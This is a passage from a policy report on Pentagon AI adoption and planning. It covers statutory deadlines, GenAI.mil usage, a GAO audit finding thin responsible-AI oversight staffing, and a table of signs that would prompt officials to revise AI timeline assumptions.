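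Other parts of the same act set deadlines that are slow compared with the pace of the technology. Basumallik and colleagues note that the Pentagon has until June 2027 to establish a standard method for assessing AI models, and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Meanwhile, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave it 120 days to review its buying procedures so that it could adopt the most advanced models quickly. In December, Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported plans to set up an Autonomous Warfare Command by October 2027. The Pentagon wants the command to have its own buying powers, which could shorten the wait for drones, but support in Congress looks doubtful.

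The White House has started a separate review with a shorter deadline. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reports that a task force including Hegseth has 120 days to advise the president on AI risks, cybersecurity and standards for advanced models. These subjects are mostly civilian, so the task force is unlikely to replace the committee's work on military plans.

### How far the Pentagon has adopted AI

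The Pentagon has adopted general AI tools quickly. Its AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said in September that up to 2 million people a week were using GenAI.mil, the department's platform for leading AI models, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Official*. He estimated that perhaps 80,000 people across the department used AI before the platform launched. He rejected calls for a slowdown, comparing one to disarming while China did not.

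The number of users is a poor measure of how much design work AI does. One of the uses officials praise most is writing reports. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told Fortune (2026) that AI can draft in five hours a report to Congress that would otherwise take 200 hours of staff time. Congress required about 1,400 such reports in 2020. If AI saved 195 hours on every one, the department would gain about 137 work-years, minus the time spent checking the drafts. That would be useful, but tiny for an organisation with millions of staff.

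The Pentagon's AI oversight staff has not grown with its use of AI. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) describes an audit that GAO published on 14 October. In February, the responsible AI division had filled three of its ten posts, and in April the department had not completed 29 of the 64 actions in its plan. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and it still had no charter.

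GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, which included tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. The results appear in KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

| Answer | Officials out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles | 4 |
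| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system after deployment | 3 |

Ten projects are too few to represent 300, and some were at an early stage. Finding risks is also a good sign if the team then deals with them. It is more concerning that the three officials did not know about monitoring, because the department cannot correct a fault in a deployed system if nobody is watching for it.

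The audit matters to the forecast dates because weak oversight can speed up or slow adoption. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, which Basumallik and colleagues quote, states that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". If the department follows this advice, it may field systems sooner, but one serious accident could make commanders refuse to use them. GAO argues, by contrast, that responsible practices help the department adopt AI faster.

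According to ExecutiveGov's *GAO Urges Pentagon to Fix Responsible AI Council, Staffing*, the Pentagon agreed to write a charter for the council and address the shortage of staff. But officials had told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the posts during a reorganisation. An older recommendation, that the Pentagon set a timetable for working out who belongs to its AI workforce, also remained open in GAO's records. Until the Pentagon knows who is in that workforce, it can hardly judge how many more people it would need if the early forecast came true.

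### When to change a plan

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to use forecasts to develop scenarios rather than build a plan around one date. Defence planners already do this for wars, preparing for an attack on Taiwan, for example, without first agreeing on how likely it is. The review recommends actions that are useful across the range of dates, such as hiring technical experts and building the means to test AI systems. It also recommends that officials say openly which of their policies depend on a particular date.

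It also recommends different evidence for different decisions. Security measures should be based on what AI can demonstrably do, even if only in a laboratory, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines. Support for research and computing should continue regardless of the forecasts, because stopping and restarting is expensive. Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on employment, provided the government has already built the means to deliver it.

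The review suggests definite triggers for revising long-timeline assumptions, but elsewhere it warns against "trip wires" that set off an automatic response. AI has already passed several thresholds that once seemed remarkable, and none of them alone changed policy dramatically. A sensible compromise is to agree in advance that a named official will conduct a review when a sign appears, but to leave the response open. The first two signs in the next table come from the review, and the others follow from the evidence on chips, aircraft, rivals and the pace of progress.

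| Sign | Position in late 2026 | Plan to review |
|---|---|---|
| AI completes software projects lasting several weeks without supervision | Agents ported Bun, but with supervision and a complete older version to copy | Software contracts and network defence |
| AI substantially automates more than half of AI research | Anthropic rated Claude as leading 26% of its research and development work in August, under supervision | Any plan based on the late forecast |
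| A processor designed by agents performs as predicted once manufactured | Nobody has manufactured the processors that agents designed in 2026 | Electronics for aircraft and ships |
| AI greatly shortens the cycle of flight test and software correction | About six months per version expected for the T-7A in 2023 | Dates of first use |
| Chinese models draw level, or unusual power use and chip shipments suggest a hidden data centre | Estimated gap of about four months | Network defence and countermeasures |
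| The time horizon takes a year or more to double, or growth in computing power falls sharply | Recent doubling time of about four months | Spending that pays only under the early forecast |

None of these signs settles a date by itself. A sign is more persuasive when a different kind of sign supports it, such as a manufactured chip alongside a rise in the share of research that AI leads.

The table includes the last sign because plans should allow for scaling back as well as expanding. A ministry that watches only for faster progress will keep adding precautions and never release money from those it no longer needs.

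Military plans may also need reviewing more than once a year. Sarma and colleagues think yearly assessments will be too slow if transformative AI arrives in the late 2020s, and the Pentagon revises its five-year programme annually. If Kokotajlo's August forecast is right, the chance that an automated coder exists will rise from 10% in January 2027 to about 50% in December, within a single budget cycle. The steering committee's quarterly meetings would suit that pace better, but the law requires them only until the end of 2027.
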